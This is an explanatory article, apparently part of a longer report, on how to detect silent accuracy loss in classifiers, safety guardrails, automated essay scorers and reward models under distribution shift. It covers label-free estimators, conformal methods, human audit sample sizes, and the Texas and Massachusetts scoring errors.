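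ATC was a clear improvement in 2022. On new photographs collected to match ImageNet, a standard image collection, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging the classifier's confidence. When the task was to recognise toxic online comments, the average error was 7.1 points for ATC and 11.0 for averaging confidence. ATC did worst when familiar classes contained kinds of object absent from the training data, with average errors between 7 and 18 points, depending on the collection. An essay on a new topic is probably closer to this case than to a new set of similar photographs.

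ATC would fail badly on the toy scorer. The scorer made no errors on Mars essays, so the threshold must lie below its lowest confidence on them, 73 percent. Its confidence on every essay about car-free cities is at least 97 percent, so ATC would estimate 100 percent accuracy, but the scorer is right about only half of them. Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in one simple setting, where a classifier partly relies on a false clue that becomes less reliable. But the proof assumes that the genuine clue keeps the same range of values. If that range narrows, the estimate can be too high.

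A single threshold also works poorly when one class is much more common than another. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that classifiers trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Its tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. In tests covering six image tasks and 6,572 settings, MOVAL's estimation error on real-world classification tasks was 43 percent lower than that of the best existing methods.

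MOVAL can also estimate how many cases of a rare class the classifier detects, which matters more for a guardrail than overall accuracy. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, a guardrail that approves everything is 99 percent accurate, so even a perfect estimate of its accuracy would not show that it misses every harmful request. But MOVAL's corrections come from labelled source data, so they may be wrong on new data for the same reason as ATC's threshold.

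### Comparing several models

If two models disagree about an essay's mark, at least one of them is wrong. The simplest agreement-based method is to train a network twice with different random settings and use the rate at which the two versions disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This can work on familiar data if the networks are well calibrated, but they often aren't on new data.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead used the change in agreement between old and new data. Earlier researchers had noticed that when many models are plotted by their accuracy on old and new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that, for neural networks, agreement between pairs of models often lies close to the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so it can reveal where the accuracy line is:

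1. Train several networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For every pair, measure how often they agree on the source data and on the new data.
3. Convert these shares with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relationship straighter. Then fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + *b*.
4. Use the same *a* and *b* to convert a network's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy.

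Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is −0.3, and a network was 90 percent accurate on the old data. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the line gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.73. Φ(0.73) is about 0.77, so the estimated accuracy on the new data is 77 percent. A more elaborate version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data. The table gives ALine-D's average error in percentage points and the R² of a straight line fitted to the agreement figures, where 1 is a perfect fit.

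| New data | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Average confidence | ATC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs similar to the old ones (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Photographs with artificial snow | 0.974 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Photographs from wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

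If the agreement figures don't lie close to a line, as in the last two rows, a developer would know not to trust the estimate. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If only the rubric changes, the points lie exactly on a line with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the method predicts no loss of accuracy.

In later tests, agreement was useful but imprecise. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the same pattern in language models fine-tuned to answer questions. But on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, the estimates had relative errors of 14 to 15 percent, even after the researchers excluded the corruptions for which agreement did not closely follow a line. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked models well on two collections of unfamiliar images, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, although the models were badly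 calibrated on both. Agreement may therefore be better for choosing between models than for estimating any one model's accuracy.

Accuracy can also be estimated by comparing the classifier with an outside model trained on much broader data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined a classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model of images and text, and measured how well the classifier matched the combination. On ten image benchmarks, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 6.7 of the best earlier method. An error of that size could hide a fall in accuracy from 90 to 84 percent.

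### When models make the same mistakes

Agreement between large language models is an especially unreliable substitute for accuracy, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even on questions that both got wrong, especially when both were accurate overall. Checking against a second strong model may therefore be less informative than it seems.

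In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right.

Judgements about text show the same problem. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models classify students' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. The models' chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The gap can be much larger. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), the language model OLMo 2 32B compared pairs of replies to hate speech. In one set-up, its agreement was 0.21 with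 experts and 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it agreed with most. But when it scored replies one at a time, it agreed more with another model than with the experts in only 50 of 124 comparisons.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves when high agreement can be trusted. A wrong answer can win a large share of the votes only if the errors concentrate on it. If the errors are always split evenly between two wrong answers, any answer with more than half the votes must be correct. If they all go to one wrong answer, no level of agreement guarantees correctness, not even unanimity, because the models can all make the same mistake. Measuring how concentrated the errors are requires knowing the correct answers. The result is discouraging for guardrails, because a decision to allow or block has only one wrong answer, so all errors go to it.

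### Training a model to predict a guardrail's errors

*CorrectGuard* gives a second model labelled examples of a guardrail's right and wrong decisions, then asks it to judge whether new decisions are right, instead of counting agreement. The method comes from Microsoft and is meant for cases when privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' requests, so nobody can label them. The second model receives each new request and the guardrail's decision, but has no access to the guardrail's internals.

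The researchers collected 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and harmless requests. They held out one dataset at a time, used the other 12 to prepare the judge, and tested it on the held-out one. This method assumes that a guardrail's mistakes on new data resemble its mistakes on known data closely enough for a judge to recognise them.

There were three kinds of judge: GPT-5.4 with written instructions and ten labelled examples, a smaller language model (such as Phi-4) fine-tuned for the task, and a simple network that used embeddings of the requests. The table shows how often each judge was right about whether the guardrail's decision was correct, averaged over the held-out datasets.

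| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | GPT-5.4, best version | Phi-4, fine-tuned | Network using embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% |

The guardrail's own accuracy is the right baseline, because a judge that approved every decision would be correct that often. GPT-5.4 beat this baseline by 26 points for the weakest guardrail and by 11 and 14 points for the other two. A version designed for stricter privacy rules, which replaced each request with a noisy binary fingerprint, changed accuracy by −0.5 to +3.1 points.

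The gains shrink for better guardrails partly because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to reject by mistake. If a guardrail's error rate is *e*, and a judge recognises a share *R* of the errors but wrongly rejects a share *F* of the correct decisions, its gain over approving everything is

*eR* − (1 − *e*)*F*

Suppose *R* is 70 percent and *F* is 8 percent. The gain is 25 points for a guardrail that is wrong 42 percent of the time, 16 points for one that is wrong 31 percent of the time, and −4 points for one that is wrong 5 percent of the time. In the last case, approving every decision would be more accurate. A good guardrail's remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Real traffic consists mostly of harmless requests, so a guardrail's error rate there is likely to be much lower than on these datasets, and a judge might improve accuracy little or not at all.

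*CorrectGuard* warns against using the judges to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy, because their stated probabilities were badly calibrated on unseen datasets. Their rankings were more useful. With the best judge for each guardrail, a company could have kept 24 to 36 percent of the decisions, with at most 10 percent of those wrong, and sent the rest to a stronger system. But the researchers used the test labels to find each cut-off in the ranking, and a company without labels for its own traffic wouldn't know where to set it.

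### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Karim and colleagues used to give each essay a set of plausible marks, guarantees how often the sets contain the correct mark but does not estimate overall accuracy. Suppose 99 marked essays and one new essay come from the same distribution, and all 100 are ranked by how improbable the scorer considered the correct mark, starting with the least improbable. The new essay is equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 90. A set that includes every mark no more improbable than the 90th lowest of the 99 known values will therefore contain the correct mark at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the scorer is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though the sets will usually be larger.

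A shift breaks the argument because the new essay is no longer equally likely to be in any position. For the toy scorer, the cut-off from Mars essays would be about 0.27, so a set includes only decisions with a probability of at least 73 percent. Every car-free cities essay gets a set containing only "fail", and half of those sets are wrong.

### Reweighting that does nothing

Importance weighting can in principle restore the guarantee under covariate shift by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. Leong tried this on the four safety classifiers from the drift benchmark, aiming for 90 percent coverage (90 percent of the sets contain the correct label). The table shows the results for paraphrased harmful prompts.

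| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting | Effective sample size, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% | 300 |

Reweighting helped only DeBERTa. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. Each embedding has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred examples the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. It classified every old example as clearly old, and every weight fell to the minimum allowed value of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect here as no weights. They also give the largest possible effective sample size, 300, which a developer could easily mistake for a good result.

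A classifier can separate two sets of embeddings even when there is no real difference between them. When Leong split one set of Text-Moderation embeddings at random, a logistic classifier told the halves apart with 94 percent accuracy on its training examples but did no better than chance on other examples. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped. On real jailbreaks, it raised coverage from 56 to 89 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 90 percent for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, reweighting failed again for both models. Leong did not test whether reducing the dimensions restores coverage for the other kinds of shift.

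The coverage figures should be read with caution, because every calibration example was harmless and every new one was labelled harmful. This difference goes beyond covariate shift, so even accurate weights would not have guaranteed 90 percent coverage. The collapse of the weights doesn't depend on the labels, so that finding still holds.

### A 10 percent limit that became 20 percent

A related method, conformal risk control, uses labelled examples to set a threshold for when a model should decline to answer, so that its error rate on the questions it does answer stays below a chosen limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 10 percent for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on multiple-choice science questions. They then kept the threshold and changed only the prompt template,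 the standard wording around each question.

| Template | Threshold | Questions answered | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Original | 87% | 7.3% |
| Formal wording | Original | 90% | 7.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Original | 67% | 20.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Reset with new labels | 36% | 6.7% |

Formal wording made almost no difference, but asking the model to reason step by step raised the error rate to twice the limit. The model also answered fewer questions, which an operator could mistake for caution. Resetting the threshold brought the error rate back below 10 percent, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions.

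A change in the mix of questions can also push the error rate above the limit. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded 10 percent in 47 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent of trials without a deliberate change in the mix. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced that share to zero, but this helps only with groups that a developer has identified in advance and has labels for.

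Moving thresholds to a different set of questions was harder still. Thresholds from a more difficult multiple-choice test were so strict for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B that neither model answered any of the science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, 25 labelled science questions were too few to set a new threshold. With 50, the model answered 28 percent of the questions, and with 500, 70 percent.

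## How many human checks does it take to find the failure?

The most direct way to find out how accurate a scorer is on new inputs is to have people judge a random sample of them. This works for any kind of shift, including a changed rubric, as long as they apply the current standard. The number of checks needed depends mainly on how small a drop in accuracy the audit has to detect.

### The size of a simple audit

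Suppose a rater marks 200 randomly chosen essays without seeing the scorer's marks, and agrees with the scorer on 80 percent of them. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

so the true rate is probably between 74.5 and 85.5 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many essays. The size of the whole batch hardly matters, and 200 essays give almost the same precision for a million essays as for ten thousand.

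Comparing two groups of essays takes more, because both samples are uncertain. Suppose the scorer agrees with raters on 80 percent of essays on the old topic and 75 percent on the new one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the audit needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

essays from each group.

| Agreement on the old topic | On the new topic | Essays needed per group |
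|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 78% | 6,500 |

A teacher could therefore find a disastrous failure in a few evenings. But an audit with 200 essays per group would miss a drop from 80 to 75 percent almost four times in five. If a large validation study has already established the 80 percent rate, about 530 new essays are enough to detect that drop.

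A state can easily afford to check 1,090 essays by hand. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) gives the Texas agency's estimate that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The engine alone scored about seven million reading responses in spring 2024, so the extra cost is at most about $3 per response. Essays cost more to score than short answers, but even at $10 each, 1,090 of them would cost about $11,000. The same audit would be much harder for a single school, because at ten minutes an essay it takes 180 hours.

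### Small groups and rare cases

An overall audit can miss a failure that affects one group. Every question in Texas's spring 2024 reading tests passed overall. But when the Texas Education Agency split the results by student group, one of the eight two-point short-answer questions did not pass for boys, and one did not pass for students still learning English.

A random sample may contain too few essays from a group to reveal a failure there. Of the 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, only 15 are low-band essays by German speakers, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. An auditor can instead draw a fixed number from every combination of group and score band. With 11 languages and three bands, 200 essays from each combination would total 6,600. The human band is unknown until a person marks the essay, so the auditor has to draw by the scorer's bands and regroup the essays by human band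 afterwards.

Auditors can oversample essays with low-confidence scores, as long as they reweight the results. Suppose 10 percent of essays are low-confidence, and an auditor checks 100 of these and 100 others. If the scorer is right on 50 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second, the simple average is 67.5 percent, but weighting each group by its share of all essays gives 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 85 = 81.5 percent.

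This kind of sampling is almost unavoidable when harmful cases are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten. A guardrail that catches eight of those ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

Suppose the guardrail receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and blocks the 10,000 with the highest scores, including 900 of the harmful ones. An auditor labels 1,000 blocked requests and 9,000 unblocked ones. The blocked sample contains about 90 harmful requests, compared with about ten in a random sample of 10,000 from all requests. But the unblocked sample contains only about one, and each request in it represents 110 unblocked requests. If the auditor finds one harmful request there, the estimated detection rate is 89 percent, close to the true 90. If the auditor finds none, which happens about 40 percent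 of the time, the estimate is 100 percent, although as many as 330 missed harmful requests would still be plausible.

Oversampling therefore finds many more of the cases that the scorer treats as doubtful or suspicious. It does little to find confident mistakes, which are the main problem in a silent failure. Finding those takes a large random sample of the inputs that look fine.

Many guardrail operators don't have a random sample. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual feedback as occasional, noisy user reports. These can't measure a detection rate, since someone whose harmful request got through has no reason to report it. *LiSA* turns the reports into rules for the guardrail and relies on each general rule according to a cautious lower limit on its accuracy. With a 5 percent limit, a rule that was right in its only trial scores 22 percent, and one that was right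 in all 20 trials scores 87 percent. The same caution makes sense for any audit with few relevant cases.

### Adding a model's judgements

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few human labels with many model labels:

estimate = model's average on all inputs + average of (human − model) on the inputs people checked

Suppose a language model checks a scorer's marks on 10,000 new essays and accepts 82 percent of the marks. People check the marks on a random 200 of these essays and accept 75 percent, while the model accepts 81 percent of the same 200. The model's acceptance rate is therefore about 6 points too high, so we estimate that people would accept about 76 percent of all 10,000 marks.

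If the model and the people agree on 90 percent of the 200 essays, the combined estimate has a margin of error of 4.4 points. The human checks alone would have a margin of 6.0 points, and it would take about 380 of them to match the combined estimate. If the model and the people agree on only 80 percent, the combined margin is 6.2 points, slightly worse than using the human checks alone. Refined versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor model less weight.

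The models in the previous section could give misleading results by making the same mistakes as the scorer. Here, human checks measure the scorer's mistakes and the formula subtracts them. This works only if the checked essays are a random sample of the new essays. A correction measured on essays about Mars could be wrong for essays about car-free cities.

### Stopping early

Checking a fixed sample of 1,000 essays is wasteful if the scorer is failing badly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm, which uses correct labels, and the betting test described earlier both let an auditor look at the result after every label.

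Suppose a testing company tolerates wrong marks on up to 20 percent of essays. It starts with a wealth of 1, doubles it each time a rater finds a wrong mark, and cuts it by a quarter each time the mark is right. If exactly 20 percent of marks are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If 40 percent are wrong, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 30 essays, and the company can stop checking and fix the scorer.

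These bets are too large to detect a small problem reliably. If 25 percent of marks are wrong, the wealth will usually shrink. Multiplying the wealth by 1.25 for each wrong mark and 0.94 for each right one would work, but would take about 400 essays on average. A company that doesn't know how many wrong marks to expect can split its starting wealth between large and small bets, though this will delay detection slightly.

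### When human raters disagree

The calculations so far assume that the rater's mark is correct. Suppose instead that raters make the right pass/fail decision 90 percent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated to the scorer's. Even a perfect scorer would then agree with a rater on only 90 percent of essays. A scorer that is right 80 percent of the time would agree on 74 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one that is right 75 percent of the time would agree on 70 percent. The five-point drop in accuracy would appear as a four-point drop in agreement, and detecting it would take about 1,970 essays per group instead of 1,090.

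Texas's tenth-grade essay shows how little human raters can agree. Two raters gave the same mark for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 3, to 59.6 percent of the random sample. One of the engine's two models matched a rater on 62.3 percent, so it agreed with a rater slightly more often than the two raters agreed with each other. Someone who saw only the model's figure might conclude that it was wrong on more than a third of essays.

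The ceiling on agreement may also be lower on a new topic, because some tasks are harder to mark. An audit therefore needs a second human reading of at least some of the new essays. Otherwise, low agreement could mean either that the scorer is failing or that people can't mark these essays consistently.

### How testing programmes check their engines

Testing programmes usually check a scoring engine on each question separately before they rely on it to score that question. ACT (2023), which runs a US college admissions test, reported such checks for the engine it used between 2016 and 2019. In 14 of 165 combinations of essay prompt and writing skill, the engine's agreement with human scores was more than 0.10 QWK below the agreement between two people, a gap that an average over all prompts would have hidden.

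Texas also compares its engine's scores with human raters' scores every day during scoring. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the two stop matching well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected responses. People score every response on the Spanish-language tests, without an engine. In spring 2024, people rescored 2.7 million responses from the reading tests, and their scores replaced the engine's.

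| Reason for human scoring | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 927,000 | 9.6% |
| Low confidence | 1,589,000 | 16.4% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,000 | 2.3% |

The random check is much larger than the others in this section. It included about 42,000 essays from the ninth grade alone, enough to measure exact agreement to within half a percentage point.

Both the engine and the human raters had more trouble scoring the low-confidence essays. The engine's average QWK with the final human score was about 0.86 in the random sample and 0.60 among low-confidence essays, a drop of 0.26. Agreement between two human raters fell by almost the same amount, from 0.74 to 0.47. A narrower range of marks may explain part of both drops, but the raters also gave identical marks 12 percentage points less often.

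The check for unfamiliar vocabulary caught very little. The retrained models flagged about 5,600 of 3.2 million essays, and on every question human raters gave at least 97 percent of the flagged essays a zero for ideas. The agency has suggested it might stop sending these essays to human raters. That would be reasonable for this test, where every student in a grade answers the same question and strange vocabulary usually means a non-answer. It would be riskier if the engine had to score essays on a topic it hadn't been trained on.

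The random check also leaves out essays that the engine automatically scores zero, which people never score. These are essays of eight words or fewer, essays that mostly copy the question or reading passage, and a few other kinds. They made up about 10 percent of all essays and nearly 16 percent in third grade. Most probably deserve a zero, but the check can't confirm it.

An unrepresentative sample can distort an audit too. The agency's contractor notes that its retraining data came mostly from responses on which two raters had agreed, which inflated the measured human agreement. On the essay questions, average QWK between raters was 0.81 in the validation sample and 0.74 in the full random sample. The engine's QWK was only about 0.01 lower in the full sample, so the distortion did no obvious harm here.

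### What rescoring requests can show

KSAT reports that Texas schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 reading tests in 2026, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in spring 2024. Human scorers did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores. These results are a poor measure of the engine's error rate because schools choose which tests to send. The changes affected less than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading responses, but nobody rescored most of the others.

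The engine had originally scored 58 percent of the tests whose scores were raised, and people had scored the other 42 percent. People score about a quarter of responses, so their scores were raised roughly twice as often as their share would suggest. But people get the borderline essays, so this doesn't show that the engine is more accurate.

Rescoring can't lower a mark, so ordinary disagreement between raters produces only increases. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the final human score for ideas differed on 41 to 51 percent of essays, depending on the grade. If half of those differences favoured the student, a human reading would raise 20 to 25 percent of randomly chosen essays, even if the engine were right on average. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests; about one-third went up* (2025) reports that 28 percent of rescored tests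 went up statewide in 2025, which is unsurprising because schools chose which tests to submit. A Texas court ruled that year that a changed score shows disagreement but can't establish which mark was right.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85 percent came back with higher scores, nearly 40 percent of them by four points or more out of ten. Statewide, about 70 percent of third-grade requests led to an increase. Schools may have been very good at finding underscored essays, or something may have gone wrong in that grade, possibly with the automatic zeros. A random audit of that year's third-grade essays could settle the question, but the newest automated-scoring report listed in the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* pages covers spring 2024.

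Texas also automatically has people rescore essays when a student is one point short of the next performance level. This puts human effort where it is most likely to change a decision, although it corrects errors in only one direction. A separate correction in September 2026 gave about 27,200 students extra credit. According to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), it concerned answers of a word, number or phrase, which the engine doesn't score.

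### The Massachusetts errors

In 2025, Massachusetts found that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in its state tests had wrong machine scores. An elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' preliminary scores didn't fit their essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. A district official read three of the essays. Two of the scores were off by one or two points, and the third was a zero out of seven for an essay the official gave a six. The state's contractor then investigated and rescored the affected essays.

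The state blamed a temporary technical issue and did not mention unfamiliar essays, so the case isn't evidence that a new topic or a new kind of student caused the errors. But the failure was silent, and the routine human checks apparently didn't expose it.

According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, people also score 10 percent of essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10. If the faulty essays were as likely to be checked as any others, people read at least 140 of them. The state hasn't explained why these checks didn't alert it to the problem. One possible reason is that the errors changed overall agreement too little to detect. Errors in 0.2 percent of essays can lower agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the margin of error is about 0.35 points even with 75,000 checked essays and 60 percent exact agreement.

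The Lowell official suggested that checking 10 percent may not be enough. Checking a larger share would help, but following up individual disagreements might help more. Gaps of six points out of seven should be rare enough to investigate every one, and a few dozen on the same day would point to a fault long before the average moved. Massachusetts has kept the reporting period in which the errors came to light, and DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* lists August 5 to August 10 as the 2026 dates for schools to report discrepancies.

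## Do reward models and model judges fail in the same way?

Some of the clues that reward models learn predict human judgements only in the training data, which is also the main weakness of essay scorers. Developers also use a reward model's scores to change the answers it will have to score next, which creates a problem that essay scorers mostly avoid. Language models that judge other models' answers have a slower version of this problem, because each generation of models writes answers unlike those the judge learned from.

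### Learning from pairs of answers

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers, A and B, to the same user prompt *x*. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which pass/fail classifiers also use. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model gives A an 82 percent chance of being preferred. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, so it is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

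Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent as any other pair 1.5 apart, so a reward model has no fixed scale on which its scores could be too high or too low. Its accuracy is usually measured as the share of pairs it ranks correctly, where guessing gets 50 percent. This training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, so a score of 2 may mean a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.

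### Unfamiliar user prompts and unfamiliar answers

A reward model's input has two parts, a prompt and an answer, and either can be unfamiliar. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the two in an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a small reward model trained to compare English summaries, and translated the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the answers (the summaries), or both into French, Spanish and German.

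| User prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. This may be partly because the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so if an unfamiliar prompt shifts both scores by the same amount, the difference doesn't change.

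The model may also hold up on unfamiliar prompts because it ignores the source text and judges only how well each summary is written. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. A model that ignored the source text would be unaffected by a strange one, but only because it never checked whether the summary was accurate.

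When a few words in the answers were replaced with random ones, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When most of the words were replaced, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal answers. A reward model's confidence depends on the gap between two scores, and two answers made of random words probably get similar scores. The toy essay scorer, by contrast, became more confident on a new topic. The reward model's good calibration on random words is of little practical use, since it may not make sense to ask which of two meaningless answers is better. The overconfidence appeared on answers that were still mostly readable, and the translated answers behaved like those with about 15 percent of their words changed.

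LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the translations with the energy score. Its AUROC was 0.73 for translated answers, 0.63 for translated prompts and 0.77 when both were translated, too low to flag individual cases reliably. For a reward model, the energy score depends mostly on the better answer's reward, so two bad answers of a familiar kind can look unfamiliar.

### Scoring with a separate head or with the model's own probabilities

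More recent work has examined which clues reward models use. Most reward models are language models with a scoring head, a set of weights that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a single number. An implicit reward model has no head, and computes the score from the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

π is the probability the model now gives to answer *y*, π_ref is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, produces an implicit one as a by-product.

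Earlier researchers had noticed that implicit reward models tend to do worse on new data than explicit ones, although both can use the same language model, training data and penalty. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to the exact words of the answers. Suppose a model can give four one-word answers, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". Training multiplies the probability of "Yes" by 2.7, divides the probability of "No" by 2.7, and then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent.

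| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 70% | +0.55 |
| Sure | 30% | 19% | −0.45 |
| No | 20% | 5% | −1.45 |
| Never | 10% | 6% | −0.45 |

The implicit reward model now ranks "Yes" above "No", but it gives "Sure" and "Never" the same reward. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-word answers and fixed internal representations, its accuracy on words absent from the training data stays at exactly 50 percent. A scoring head can do better because each training step raises the score of every answer whose representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. If the language model represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly, training the head to prefer "Yes" also raises its score for "Sure".

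With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do much worse than chance. In one experiment, implicit reward models and models with a scoring head both learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the models with a scoring head were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time.

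The results were less one-sided on realistic data. The table averages six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scoring head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Other chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Other answers from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
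| Maths | A different maths collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A scoring head helped most when the wording or language changed but the task did not, though even then accuracy on chat fell by almost nine points. On maths and code, the implicit models trained on chat did better by ten points, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. In the last row, which is the closest match to an essay scorer on a new topic, both types were almost perfect on the maths collection they had trained on and close to guessing on chat and code.

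The study also rules out the popular explanation that implicit models are weak because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The researchers trained both types to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model recognised 99.3 percent of new cases correctly, slightly more than the model with a scoring head, but couldn't produce a single correct route.

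### From one set of preferences to another

A broader test is to change the collection of comparisons, much like training an essay scorer on ASAP and testing it on PERSUADE. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with three collections about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B correctly ranked pairs from each collection after training on the original preference labels from one helpfulness collection.

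| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 77.3% | 64.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 71.5% | 72.6% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3 percent on that collection and 61.0 percent on Anthropic Helpful. Not all of this 18-point drop comes from the shift, because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, and even a model trained on it reached only 72.6 percent. Comparing the two models on Anthropic Helpful is fairer, and puts the loss from training on the wrong collection at about 12 points.

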